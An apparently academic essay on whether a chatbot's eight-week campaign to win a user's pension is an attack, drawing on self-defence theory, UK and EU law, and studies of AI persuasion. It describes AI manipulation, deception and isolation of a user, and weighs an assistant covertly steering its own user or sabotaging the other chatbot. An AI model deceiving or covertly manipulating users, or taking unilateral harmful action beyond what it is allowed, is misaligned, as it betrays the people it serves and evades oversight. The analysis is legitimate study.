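Elga (2023), in *Against the no-difference argument*, has a neat reply to people who defend small harms one at a time. A victim is attached to a machine that can run at any level from 0, which is painless, to 1000, which is horrible. The victim cannot distinguish neighbouring levels. The defence he attacks combines two claims:

- No level is worse for the victim than the level just below it.
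- If an act is guaranteed not to make the victim worse off, and only the victim's well-being is at stake, the act is permissible.

Suppose a fair lottery with a thousand tickets, one for each level from 0 to 999, will decide the victim's level. Someone proposes to raise the level on every ticket by one, so that they run from 1 to 1000. The first claim implies that the victim will be no worse off whichever ticket comes up, so the second claim implies that the change is permissible.

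But both sets of tickets contain levels 1 to 999, with the same chances. The only difference is that the first set also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of no pain, while the second has a one-in-a-thousand chance of horrible pain instead. Replacing the first set with the second makes the victim's prospects worse and is impermissible when nothing else is at stake, so the two claims cannot both be true.

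The operator therefore cannot excuse every message by saying that each made no difference. Elga can show this without identifying a harmful step. On some theories of vagueness, it is false that every step is harmless, even though we cannot truly say of any particular step that it does the harm.

### Harm without an attacker

Many small contributions can add up to serious harm without anyone attacking anyone. Joel Feinberg, an American legal philosopher, called such harms accumulative in *Harm to Others* (1984). Air pollution is the standard example. The exhaust of a million cars can make a city's air dangerous, even though one car's exhaust hurts nobody. Banning all driving would be absurd and allowing unlimited driving would be harmful, so on Feinberg's account the legislature has to decide how much pollution to tolerate and who may produce it. Until it does, it is hard to say which drivers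 are at fault.

Ana might come to distrust her sister because of the chatbot, a podcast about greedy relatives and an online forum, none of which had anything to do with her pension. This could hurt her badly, but it would be more like smog than torture. She would need better information, and perhaps better regulation, but her assistant would have nobody to defend her against. McMahan thinks a person acting alone can act very wrongly by adding to suffering from other sources, even insect bites. But the torturers in his examples, unlike the podcaster, know about the suffering and intend to add to it.

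Small steps of influence can add up to an attack only if they have a common source or a shared aim, or at least involve someone who knows what he is contributing to.

### Three places to put the start

Suppose the operator does plan to get Ana's pension. The attack could begin with the first manipulative message, or once the messages form a pattern, or only when Ana is about to make the transfer.

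The first manipulative message probably comes in week 2, because small talk about the weather neither deceives Ana nor bypasses her judgement. It might come earlier if the chatbot lied on the first evening about who runs it. Dating the attack from the first manipulative message follows directly from the premise that manipulation is already a wrong. The weakness of this approach is that a single insincere compliment is the same act whether or not anything follows it. If the operator went out of business in week 3, hardly anyone would say that the chatbot's flattery had been an attack on Ana.

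At the other extreme, the attack might begin in week 8, when the chatbot presses for the transfer. Until then the operator could abandon the plan, and Ana has lost no money beyond the small payment. But this view treats everything that makes the final request effective as mere preparation, even though the request would be harmless if Ana still talked to her sister. Waiting for the request before defending her is like letting the torturer deliver 999 of his shocks because agony has not yet set in.

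The middle position is more convincing. By week 4 the chatbot has won Ana's affection, collected her confidences and started to undermine her sister, the one person who checks her finances. Each of these could be innocent alone, but together they form a progression, in which the chatbot uses the trust it gained in earlier weeks to cast doubt on her sister. If it had only flattered Ana for eight weeks, there might never have been an attack, however many messages it sent.

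An attack may begin before anyone can tell that it has begun. A judge who saw the whole record in week 9 might reasonably say that the attack started in week 2, with the flattery that made the rest possible. But in week 2, an assistant that had only the messages would have had no good reason to say so. If it also had an operator's written plan, it could treat the campaign like a missile in flight from the day of its launch, perhaps even in week 1. Harmful measures would still be unnecessary then, because a warning that early would be very likely to work.

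### How the law treats a course of conduct

In England and Wales, Parliament has criminalised some conduct that builds up over time. Under section 76 of the *Serious Crime Act 2015*, it is an offence to "repeatedly or continuously" behave in a controlling or coercive way towards a partner, former partner or relative if this has a serious effect on the victim and the offender knows or ought to know that it will. "Serious effect" means that the victim fears violence on at least two occasions, or suffers serious alarm or distress that substantially disrupts their daily life. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

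Nobody has to identify a decisive act to treat gradual influence as an attack. The CPS, which prosecutes most crime in England and Wales, warns its prosecutors in *Controlling or Coercive Behaviour in an Intimate or Family Relationship* that the conduct may seem innocent if they look at each incident in isolation, and that the victim may not recognise it as abuse. Prosecutors must consider its cumulative impact. The behaviours listed include isolating a person from friends and family, as the chatbot does to Ana in week 4. The *controlling or coercive behaviour statutory guidance* adds that a repeated pattern of abuse can do more harm than a single violent incident.

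The offence would not cover Ana's case, though, because the operator is neither her partner nor her relative. Even a husband who did the same things might not be guilty of it, because Ana is not frightened or distressed and looks forward to the conversations. Ordinary fraud law comes closer to covering her case. Under England's Fraud Act 2006, a person commits fraud as soon as he dishonestly makes a false statement intending to gain by it, even if the victim sees through it and loses nothing.

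Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the underlying goal is to protect people's ability to make autonomous decisions. But manipulation without actual or likely harm does not breach the ban, so EU legislators did not fully adopt the premise that manipulation is enough of a wrong on its own. They did accept that the authorities can step in before the harm occurs.

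The European Commission's *Recital 29*, the part of the Act's preamble that explains the ban, refers to harms that "may be accumulated over time". It names harm to financial interests, so a lost pension could count. Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not rules themselves. The phrase also comes just after a sentence about exploiting people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or poverty, so a lawyer for the operator could argue that it covers only harm to those people. The more natural reading is that slow harm counts for everybody, because the reasons for the ban don't depend on how quickly the harm arrives.

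These laws make it harder to dismiss a campaign as a set of unrelated messages, but they do not show that Ana's assistant may strike back. Criminal laws define what the state may punish, usually after the event, when a court can review the whole pattern. A defender has to act while the campaign is still under way, with less evidence. Some crimes, such as tax evasion, also do not entitle people to use force against the offender.

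The two questions are somewhat connected. English law allows reasonable force to prevent a crime, so whether conduct is criminal can matter to a defender. But the force must be reasonable, and regulators enforce the EU ban by fining companies. If anything, the regulators' powers strengthen Fletcher's argument that the assistant should report the operator rather than act alone.

### Friends, teachers and advertisers

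If a connected series of influences is an attack, then friends, teachers and advertisers all seem to be attackers. Over weeks, friends trade confidences, grow to trust each other and end up doing things for each other that they would never do for a stranger. Teachers plan months of lessons towards a result that the pupil can't yet see, and advertisers routinely repeat their messages.

Gradual influence counts as an attack only if it is manipulative, not just because its effects accumulate. A good maths teacher influences her pupils gradually too, but she gives reasons at every stage that they could check. Li and colleagues add that a change in a user is not evidence of harm until someone has specified the adverse outcome. A helpful test is whether the influence would still work if it were disclosed. A teacher could show her pupils the whole syllabus on the first day and teach just as well,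 whereas Ana would presumably delete the app if the operator showed her its eight-week plan.

The test does not fully answer the objection. Real friends sometimes flatter and sulk to get their way, and a lot of advertising works by associating a product with affection or status, which is a weak reason to buy it. The European Commission's recital exempts common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with the law, but does not explain why they should be exempt. The best answer is probably that a little manipulation is a small wrong that people can dismiss. It becomes an attack that might justify defensive harm only if it is part of a connected effort to cause a serious loss. An advertiser who spent eight weeks cutting Ana off from her sister to sell her a ruinous investment would be no better than the chatbot's operator.

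### The lack of a sharp beginning

No single message turns flattery into a pattern. If thirty messages are enough, twenty-nine surely are too, and we could repeat this reasoning until the first greeting counted as a pattern. Someone might conclude that there is no attack at all, or that it starts whenever an overly cautious assistant says it does.

Most useful distinctions have blurred edges. Midnight is clearly night, even though no exact second marks when night begins. Elga's lottery shows that a series can go wrong even if nobody can say where. An assistant can handle this by acting only in clear cases, where removing any one message would still leave a pattern. It can also choose a reasonable line in advance, as Quinn's man might choose to stop at a setting that is still comfortable. Setting 300 may be no better than 301, but he is much safer with an arbitrary limit than with none.

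A defender who waits for a clear case may act too late. If the pattern becomes unmistakable only in week 6, and Ana stops listening to the assistant in week 5, waiting will have lost the best chance to protect her. There may still have been an attack in week 5, since a defender can sometimes be too uncertain to act against a real attack, as also happens with physical ones.

### Ana's own part in it

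It may seem strange to say that Ana is under attack, because the plan, unlike a knife attack, cannot succeed without the victim's help. The pension will move only if she moves it. She opens the app every evening, answers the questions and can change her mind at any time up to week 8.

A fraud victim hands over the money herself, but we don't say that she robbed herself, because the fraudster gets the money through her choice. An attack can also be under way even though it may well fail, so the possibility that Ana will refuse doesn't show that she isn't under attack. And the self-torturer's case suggests that the power to stop offers less protection than it seems to, since he can stop in any week and so one more step never looks dangerous.

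The intended victim's participation also gives the assistant an option that few defenders have. A truthful warning can end the attack by persuading her to stop cooperating.

What Ana knows also matters. She agreed to chat, but she could not agree to a plan she had never heard of. If the assistant showed her the evidence and she said she didn't mind, because she likes the company and thinks the new pension is fine, it would be much harder to describe the later messages as an attack on her. They could still be one, since the European Commission's recital also covers people who are aware of a technique but cannot resist it. But the assistant would need real evidence that Ana could not resist, and her disagreement with the assistant does not count as evidence.

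### Whose attack is it?

A campaign system may have no intentions, and it is then hard to see how it could be an aggressor. Steinhoff requires an attacker to have shown an intention to attack. In an example from Robert Nozick, a villain throws a man down a well, and the man's fall will crush the person at the bottom. The falling man isn't doing anything, so Steinhoff does not count him as an attacker or force against him as self-defence. Ferzan likewise holds that aggression requires someone to act on a hostile intention. The answer for Ana depends on whether we are asking about the chatbot, its operator, or an unplanned effect of training.

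If the chatbot's working notes include "reduce her trust in the sister before raising the pension", this looks like an intention, provided an intention is just a plan that guides later behaviour. People who think intentions require understanding or consciousness will disagree, and no experiment will easily settle it. The assistant often doesn't need an answer. If the chatbot has no intentions, it is still dangerous property, and Steinhoff notes that the German emergency justification extends to damaging dangerous property. Blocking the chatbot or corrupting its notes on Ana would then be more like stopping a runaway lorry than fighting a robber. The assistant would still need a reason, just as someone would need a reason to cut down a 500-year-old oak even though, as Steinhoff remarks, the oak has no right against them.

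The operator is the more important target, because most of the harmful measures the assistant might take would fall on the operator. An operator who designed the campaign to get pensions is an aggressor on every account considered so far, once the campaign has gone far enough to count as an attack. The operator is still an aggressor if software wrote the messages, just as someone who fires a missile is still an aggressor if the missile steers itself.

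Many cases will be less clear-cut. An operator might have told the chatbot only to increase revenue, while knowing that some users had emptied their savings. The coercive control offence applies to people who ought to know what they are doing to their victims, and under the European Commission's recital a company can breach the ban without intending significant harm. This operator knowingly took the risk, so could also be liable under McMahan's and Otsuka's accounts. The operator would probably not meet Steinhoff's requirement of a visible intention to attack, so he would have to treat the case as an emergency, with tighter limits on defence.

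The hardest case is one that nobody planned. A company might train its chatbot to keep users talking and to sell them things. If isolated users talk more and buy more, the training could gradually favour replies that isolate people, without anyone at the company noticing. Li and colleagues describe a comparable effect in social media, where ranking systems and engagement targets can shape people's behaviour without anyone intending harm. Ana might go through the same eight weeks with such a chatbot and lose the same pension. Calling this an attack would be misleading, because there would be no attacker and the harm would be an unintended side effect of one company's training.

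The company's ignorance would not by itself make it blameless. The recital makes some allowance for distortions caused by unforeseeable factors external to the AI system, but the effects of a company's own training are not external, and after years of experience with social media they are not very hard to foresee. That is a good reason to fine the company or make it compensate Ana, but a weaker reason to treat it as an aggressor in week 4. On Steinhoff's view, the company might be entitled to resist whatever the assistant did to it.

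The assistant can often clarify this case by telling the company what its chatbot is doing. If the company investigates and fixes the problem, it was not an aggressor, and Ana is safe without anyone having harmed the company. If it reads the evidence and leaves the chatbot running, it can no longer say that nobody chose the result, and it begins to resemble the soldier who watches his missile and does not press the button. The same message would warn a dishonest company that someone is watching, so an assistant that suspects a deliberate plan should save the record first, and may do better to write to the regulator.

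## Whether AI influence builds up: studies over days and weeks

Ana's case assumes that eight weeks of conversation can do what one evening cannot. The argument for defending her early requires that the chatbot's influence accumulates, that it lasts from one conversation to the next, and that Ana becomes harder for her assistant to reach. Researchers have only recently begun studies that could test whether people respond to AI systems this way, by following the same users for days or weeks.

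Closeness, trust, belief and harmful action are separate outcomes, and a rise in one does not prove a rise in another. Ana could feel closer to the chatbot every week without trusting its advice about money. She could trust the advice and still think well of her sister, or she could come to suspect her sister without moving the pension.

### Four patterns

Suppose we could score the chatbot's influence on Ana in points, and the first week added ten. The table uses invented numbers to show her total under four patterns.

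| Pattern | What happens after week 1 | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 4 | Week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Each week adds another 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Compounding | Each week adds 20 per cent more than the week before | 10 | 22 | 54 | 165 |
| Levelling off | Each week adds half as much as the week before | 10 | 15 | 19 | 20 |
| Fading | The messages stop, and half of what is left disappears each week | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

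Real influence could combine these patterns. If the chatbot adds ten points every week while half of Ana's existing total fades, her totals are 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75. They would be the same if nothing faded but she got used to the messages, so that each week added half as many points as the last. If each week adds *d* points and a fraction *r* of the old total remains, the total approaches a ceiling of *d*/(1 − *r*). With *d* at 10 and *r* at 0.9, the ceiling is 100 and Ana reaches 57 after eight weeks. To tell fading from habituation, someone would have to pause the messages and see whether her total falls.

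The strongest case for early defence depends on AI influence compounding over time. The trust the chatbot wins in week 3, for instance, might make its remarks about the sister more convincing in week 4. Li and colleagues suggest, for example, that a request for information may become more persuasive once the user trusts the system, and that details she shared for separate purposes may reveal more in combination. They present these as mechanisms to investigate and do not claim to have observed them.

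A study needs at least three measurements to distinguish the patterns, because two points always fit a straight line. It also needs a comparison group with less exposure, to check whether the change would have happened anyway. Most of the studies below lack one or the other.

### What one conversation leaves behind

Most experiments on AI persuasion involve a single conversation, so they can show whether an effect fades but not whether effects build up over repeated conversations. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed a political issue with a language model for two to ten turns. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that, at a follow-up in September 2026, 14 per cent of the AI's persuasive effect remained,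 compared with 5 per cent for human persuaders. In its research on charity, neither the AI nor professional canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision that participants made about four and a half months later.

These results allow a rough estimate for longer campaigns. If 40 per cent of an effect remains after a month and it fades at a constant rate, about 80 per cent remains after a week. Eight weekly conversations would then have a little over four times the effect of one, and more weekly conversations could never raise this above about five times. This assumes that later conversations work as well as the first, which is the point in dispute.

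Belief and action can be only loosely connected in single conversations too. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that talking to an AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. But across fifteen combinations of model and conversation type, those that changed attitudes most were not reliably those that produced the most signatures. The same was true across eight persuasion strategies. With so few combinations and strategies to compare, the study could have missed a weak correlation. Still, it would be unsafe to infer that Ana is about to move her pension because her opinion of her sister has changed.

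### Five days of advice

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, followed 992 people who discussed their relationships with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The control group's model retained no information between days. A second group's model received summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third group's model received a profile based on a survey. Participants rated the model after every session.

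Repeated exposure did more than personalisation to change how competent, useful and close the model seemed, though personalisation did affect how people shared information and sought advice. This suggests that talking to a model every day can make people feel closer to it even if it remembers nothing about them. It is also weak evidence against one way influence could build up, in which the system exploits what it learned on earlier days. However, five days gives a model little to remember, and the researchers planned the study to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, so they could easily have missed a smaller benefit from memory.

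All three groups had the same five sessions, so the evidence about exposure comes from comparing the same people on different days. Differences between days could also arise because the topic changed daily, or because people may answer a questionnaire differently once they have seen it a few times. The study also left out anyone who missed a session, and people who disliked the model may have been more likely to miss one.

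In an early trial, the team noticed that the model sometimes made conversations more emotional, and they changed its instructions to prevent this. An operator who wanted Ana's pension would probably have kept the original instructions. The main study may therefore underestimate how close people can grow to a less restrained chatbot in five days.

### A week with a false friend

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* reports a seven-day experiment that is closer to Ana's case. Its 22 participants each messaged a human and an AI on WhatsApp, and they came to trust the AI more. They believed that both partners were people, and the AI had instructions to deny being an AI. Both partners followed an agenda that the researchers had adapted from scammers' playbooks. The AI's clearest advantage was in emotional trust, and participants did not rate it as significantly more reliable than the human. They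 sent the AI 70 to 80 per cent of their messages.

On the last day, each partner asked participants to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46 per cent (ten people) and the human 18 per cent (four). The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, so some participants may simply have found the productivity app more appealing.

These results don't show that trust grew day by day, because the researchers measured trust in each partner only once, at the end. It could have risen steadily or reached its final level on the second day. No one received the request on day one, so although fewer people would presumably have agreed then, we don't know how many fewer. The researchers also told participants to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, and ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out. The researchers acknowledge that installing an app has much lower stakes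 than investing money, and that their figures do not predict financial losses.

Real romance scams last for weeks or months, and victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. This doesn't prove that influence builds up, because scammers also select their targets. The same researchers interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, and found that scammers constantly drop people who reply rarely, have little money or keep expressing doubts. If the people who eventually lose their savings are mostly those who were least suspicious from the start, the scam can succeed without anyone's resistance having fallen. Ana's operator might filter users in the same way, for example by dropping those who mention a sensible sister.

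Scammers seem to believe in gradual escalation. They let victims make small early "wins" on a fake investment platform, and often let them withdraw real money, before pressing them for larger sums. Ana's small payment in week 6 could serve a similar purpose. Scammers have good reason to drop methods that don't work, so their use of this one is some evidence that it does. But we can't tell from this how much of their success comes from changing victims rather than choosing susceptible ones.

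### Four weeks with a chatbot

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers varied whether the chatbot used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and whether the conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended. They measured loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

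The updated version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effect of the assigned conditions on these outcomes. But participants who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, whichever group they were in. So did those who trusted it more or found it more socially attractive.

The researchers did not assign how many hours people used the app, so the association with heavy use does not establish that each extra hour added to people's dependence. Lonely people have more reason to open the app, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Li and colleagues make the same point about isolation, which an assistant may cause or which may lead people to use one.

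The null result suggests that the type of voice and conversation made little difference. It does not show that four weeks of chatting had no effect, because every group used a chatbot. The trial measured wellbeing and dependence, so it cannot show whether four weeks of chatting would make people easier to persuade.

### Does a longer conversation give more leverage?

Companion apps already pressure users who say goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) collected 200 replies from each of six apps to farewell messages. Across five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies used emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at a secret. The sixth app, Flourish, gave no manipulative replies. The manipulative replies came after only four exchanges.

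The tactics kept people in the conversation, at least for a minute or two. In an experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Those who received a polite farewell sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for 16 seconds. Those told that the companion wanted to say "one more thing" sent 3.6 more and stayed for about 98 seconds.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether a longer conversation would make this tactic more effective. They randomly assigned 1,160 people to talk with the companion for either 5 or 15 minutes before saying goodbye. The tactic had practically the same effect in both groups, whether measured in seconds, messages or words. With nearly 300 people in each of the four conditions, a large advantage from the longer conversation would probably have shown up.

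This is good evidence that AI influence can work without building up first, but much weaker evidence about Ana. The extra ten minutes are trivial next to three weeks of confidences, and sending a few more messages is harmless compared with moving a pension. The tactic also works through curiosity, which a stranger can arouse. De Freitas and colleagues found no sign that guilt kept people talking in their experiments, but they suggest that tactics based on guilt or obligation might become stronger in much longer or more intimate relationships.

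### Opinions over four weekly debates

Several of the studies so far measured feelings about the AI, but *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) collected data on opinions. In spring 2025, 770 Italian adults each had four weekly conversations with a language model. Each person discussed climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation, with the same topic and model every week. After each conversation, participants rated how much it had changed their views and how strongly they still held their original arguments. They also imagined dividing €100 between themselves and a relevant charity, as a stand-in for behaviour.

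Four rounds of measurement could in principle distinguish all the patterns except fading after the conversations end, and the researchers have published the data so that others can look for them. The ratings of opinion change need careful interpretation because they don't record direction. A person who reports a moderate change every week may have moved steadily towards the model's view or back and forth. The question about original arguments is more useful, since a campaign that was wearing someone down should lower that score from week to week.

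Even a steady decline would be hard to interpret. Every participant talked to a model, so no control group answered the questions without the conversations. Of the 2,644 people who registered, only 814 completed all four sessions, and 770 of those passed the quality checks. If people who found the model irritating or unconvincing left early, the results would overstate how long its influence lasted.

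The conversations were also very different from Ana's. The researchers secretly instructed the models to point out fallacies in participants' arguments and not to let them change the subject, while on-screen prompts encouraged participants to demand details and offer counterarguments. This is more like a weekly debating class than a friendship, and four weeks of it might well make people better at resisting AI persuasion. We can therefore learn more from the dataset about open argument than about manipulation.

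### Getting used to it

Influence may also level off because people stop noticing a message they have seen many times. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?*, studied this with fitness videos. They used AI to put each participant's face on the body of a fitter person doing the exercise. In a one-week trial with 28 people, the videos improved performance, but encouragement in a clone of the participant's own voice had no significant effect.

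The team then compared the videos with a control condition in 31 people over 28 days. The video group continued to perform better, but its improvement slowed after about two weeks. In interviews, participants said they had got used to the videos but had also adopted the fitter self as their own goal.

So the videos became much less able to cause further change, but the change they had already caused remained. If Ana responds to flattery in the same way, it might stop increasing her affection for the chatbot by week 3 without that affection declining, so her assistant could not rely on boredom to protect her.

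That is a lot to conclude from a small study whose participants presumably all wanted to get fitter. Bodies also have limits, so some slowing was likely however motivating the videos were. Participants saw similar videos throughout, whereas a chatbot can try something new when flattery becomes less effective, as Ana's does in week 4 when it starts talking about her sister.

### A doubtful claim about slower recovery

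*When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2026) claims to have measured a compounding effect of manipulation. The researchers gave 120 people twelve tasks in a session of about 40 minutes. Some of the AI's responses appealed to authority, urgency, popularity or altruism, and others were neutral. The researchers also assessed the effects a day and a week later. They report that three or more manipulative interactions reduced people's rate of recovery by an average of 28 per cent.

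This would be very useful evidence for early defence if it were sound, but there are reasons not to rely on it. Asif and colleagues give no confidence interval or significance test for the 28 per cent, and it is unclear whom they compared. Their statistics imply that every participant experienced all four kinds of manipulation, so everyone had at least four manipulative interactions by the end of the session, which leaves no comparison group with fewer than three.

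The recovery rate itself comes from a mathematical model, adapted from models of epidemics, which sorts people into susceptible (*S*), influenced (*I*) and recovered (*R*). The equation for influenced people is

d*I*/d*t* = *βSI* − (*α* + *ν*)*I*

where *β* is the rate at which manipulation takes hold, *α* is recovery through awareness and *ν* is the effect of repeated exposure. So the model assumes from the start that repetition matters. As printed, it also has the wrong sign. A positive *ν* makes the influenced group shrink faster, which is the opposite of slower recovery. And because *ν* does not appear in the equations for the other two groups, the people it removes from *I* vanish from the model.

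Other figures are also odd. The neutral condition has a recovery rate of 0.68, although it contained no manipulation to recover from. The paper gives an effect size of 0.41 for the main comparison of conditions, but the test statistic printed beside it implies about 0.19. It also gives two different correlations, 0.71 and 0.90, for what seems to be the same pair of measures. The study therefore gives little reason to think that repeated manipulation is harder to recover from, though it may well be.

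### Does resistance fall?

Ana's resistance is her readiness to doubt the chatbot, refuse its requests and listen to someone who contradicts it. A direct test of whether it falls over time would randomly assign users to receive the same truthful warning in either the first week or the fifth, then compare how many in each group acted on it. None of these studies did that, so they don't establish whether weeks of AI influence make people less responsive to warnings.

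Other long trials have mostly addressed different questions. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, describe controlled studies that lasted three to twelve weeks and measured outcomes such as loneliness, intimacy and dependence. For instance, Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, studied the social effects of companion chatbots in a trial with 183 people, which lasted 21 days according to Mitchell and colleagues. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such studies lose participants, and that people who know researchers are recording them may not behave as they would in private. Ethics also limits what researchers can test. The romance-scam researchers kept their experiment to seven days partly to limit emotional attachment, and it would be unethical to repeat Ana's eight weeks with real people and their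 pensions.

The indirect evidence is mixed. Some participants in the romance-scam experiment began to suspect that their AI partner was not human, but nearly all of them convinced themselves otherwise. One asked the agent and believed its answer that it was typing between work projects. When the agent forgot someone's name, an apology was enough. These participants were easy to reassure, but we don't know whether they would have been just as easy to reassure on the first day.

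After the experiment, the researchers revealed that one of the two partners had been an AI, and 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. About 11 would have done so by guessing. Growing fond of a partner over a week had not stopped them from recognising the truth when a credible person told them. This is only partly encouraging for Ana's assistant, because the conversations had ended and the AI could no longer explain the evidence away, whereas Ana's chatbot may still be talking to her every evening. Hindsight also makes odd moments look more telling than they did at the time, and participants had no savings at stake and no reason to suspect the researchers' motives.

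Manipulation can also increase resistance. In another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, 1,137 people read an exchange in which an AI companion responded to a goodbye. When the companion pretended to grab the user's arm, people's average intention to stop using the app was 74 on a 100-point scale, compared with 46 after a neutral reply. A needy plea had almost as strong an effect. The promise of "one more thing" did not raise the figure, though readers recognised it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. The participants only imagined being users, but the pattern is plausible. A clumsy campaign might drive Ana away by itself, while a subtle one would leave her no more suspicious than before.

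Ana might also become harder to correct, without becoming more gullible, because she talks to fewer people who would contradict the chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues found that getting advice from an AI can affect how willing people say they are to seek advice from other people. They also cite a study by Ibrahim and colleagues, which lasted three weeks according to Mitchell and colleagues, in which exposure to flattering AI reduced people's satisfaction with human company. Neither result shows that users cut themselves off from anyone. But if the chatbot made her sister's advice seem tiresome by comparison, Ana might stop asking for it, even if the chatbot never lied about her sister.

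With so little general evidence, the assistant would do better to watch Ana herself. If she checked its corrections in week 2 but ignores similar ones in week 5, that change is better evidence about her resistance than any of these averages. She may have other reasons, such as a busy month or a run of corrections that turned out to be wrong, so the assistant should ask her before concluding that she has stopped listening.

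## When waiting costs more than acting

Each week that Ana's assistant watches the chatbot, it learns more about what the chatbot is doing but may become less able to protect her. In week 2 it therefore has to choose between acting on weak evidence and waiting for better evidence, perhaps with a worse chance of success. The necessity condition ought to help with this choice, but the version used so far depends only on whether a less harmful response would protect the defender "well enough". That phrase needs a more exact meaning, and the condition has to cover responses made at different times.

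### Necessity as a comparison of risks

In defining necessary harm, Lazar (2012), in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, counts harm to everyone and weights it morally, with harm to an attacker counting for less than the same harm to a bystander. This corrects a simpler definition that ignores bystanders, under which harm is necessary if the defender could not avert the threat by doing less harm to the attacker. If shooting the attacker in the arm or the leg would stop her equally well, but the leg shot might also hit a passer-by, the defender should aim for the arm.

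He also judges necessity by the evidence available to the defender, as in the case of the unknown trapdoor. Otherwise hardly any killing in self-defence would be necessary, because a perfectly placed bullet would nearly always have disabled the attacker without killing her.

Lazar's last correction deals with defences that differ in their chances of working. If a defender had to use the mildest means with any chance of success, he would have to try disarming his attacker with a 0.1 chance of survival, even if shooting her gave him a 0.9 chance. If he were allowed to maximise his chances, he could kill her to raise them by only 0.05. Lazar tries treating "similar" chances as equal, but the same problem recurs at the cutoff for what counts as similar.

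He concludes that no threshold will work and that the defender must compare his options in pairs. A defensive harm is necessary if and only if a reasonable person with the defender's evidence would judge that, compared with each less harmful option, it reduces the risk to the victims by enough to justify the extra risk of morally weighted harm.

Lazar illustrates this with pairs of numbers, where the first is the harm a defence risks inflicting and the second is the harm it can be expected to avert. An option of [11, 10] is unnecessary if [10, 10] is available, because the extra unit of harm achieves nothing. An option of [15, 14] is also unnecessary if [10, 10] is available, because it can be expected to avert four more units of harm but risks inflicting five more.

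Steinhoff objects that this approach can make an innocent defender accept extra danger for his attacker's sake. Lazar finds it implausible that an attacker's interests should count for nothing whenever killing her is slightly safer, but Steinhoff complains that Lazar never explains why. Steinhoff also points out that Lazar lets a defender kill as many culpable attackers as necessary to save his own life. He asks why a defender who may kill a hundred attackers to save one life may not kill one to remove a one per cent risk of death.

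This is a good argument about culpable attackers. As Steinhoff notes, his view is compatible with Lazar's definition, which doesn't fix how much weight an attacker's interests get. Someone who gives them almost no weight will conclude that the defender may use the gun.

The objection is weaker in Ana's case. Steinhoff reserves his generous rule for imminent or ongoing attacks, and it is doubtful that there is one in week 2. Covert steering also harms Ana, whose interests nobody has a reason to discount. For a harm like that, the assistant needs something like Lazar's comparison, even if Steinhoff is right about gunmen.

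### Waiting as one of the options

In Lazar's examples the defender chooses once, and if he does nothing he suffers the attack. Ana's assistant, by contrast, can do nothing in week 2 and decide again in week 4. Lazar leaves open when evidence counts as available to a defender. Week 4's evidence is clearly not available in week 2, but the assistant already knows that more is coming. A reasonable agent would therefore include "wait, and act if the evidence turns out to be strong" among its options.

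Waiting rarely protects the victim exactly as well as acting now. In *Proportionality and Necessity*, Hurka (2008) argues about last resort in war that the alternatives to fighting often achieve fewer of the same goods and some carry their own risks, so a government has to compare the whole balance of benefits and harms.

Writers on preventive war have argued about the value of waiting. In *Preventive War Commentary* (2004), the American judge Richard Posner asked what should follow if the danger of attack is remote rather than imminent. A reader commenting on *Posner and Becker Comedy Gold* (2004), a blog post about his analysis, pointed out that it left out a disadvantage of attacking now. Nobody can undo the start of a war, so a government that attacks now gives up the chance to attack later, perhaps on better terms. Investors call the value of keeping such a choice open "option value".

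Another post on the same blog, *Incompleteness and the precautionary principle* (2004), describes the disadvantage of waiting. Over a few months a supposed threat will either grow or fade, and if it grows, the government may have to fight from a weaker position. The post argues that supporters of striking first tend to exaggerate this disadvantage and underestimate how unpredictable war is. Eric Posner and Alan Sykes are more favourable to early force. In *Optimal War and Jus Ad Bellum* (2005), they model how states decide whether to use force against "rogue" states, and argue that under certain conditions the law should perhaps allow it before a threat is imminent.

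Waiting provides more information but weakens the defence. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much the defender would learn and how much weaker the defence would become.

### A worked example

The figures here are invented. Suppose losing the pension would do Ana 100 units of harm, and in week 2 the chance that she will lose it is 0.2. The assistant could covertly steer her away from the chatbot, for instance by working on her mood. Steering does 10 units of harm whether or not the threat is real, because it manipulates her either way. Its chance of success is 0.9 in week 2 and 0.7 in week 4.

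The expected loss without steering is 0.2 × 100 = 20. Steering in week 2 prevents nine-tenths of that loss, or 18, but causes 10 units of harm, so its net value is 8.

If the assistant waits until week 4, it will have seen more messages. There is a 0.2 probability that they raise its estimate of the chance of loss to 0.8, and a 0.8 probability that they lower it to 0.05. The average is still 0.2 (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05), because an assistant that expected new evidence to raise its estimate should have raised it already.

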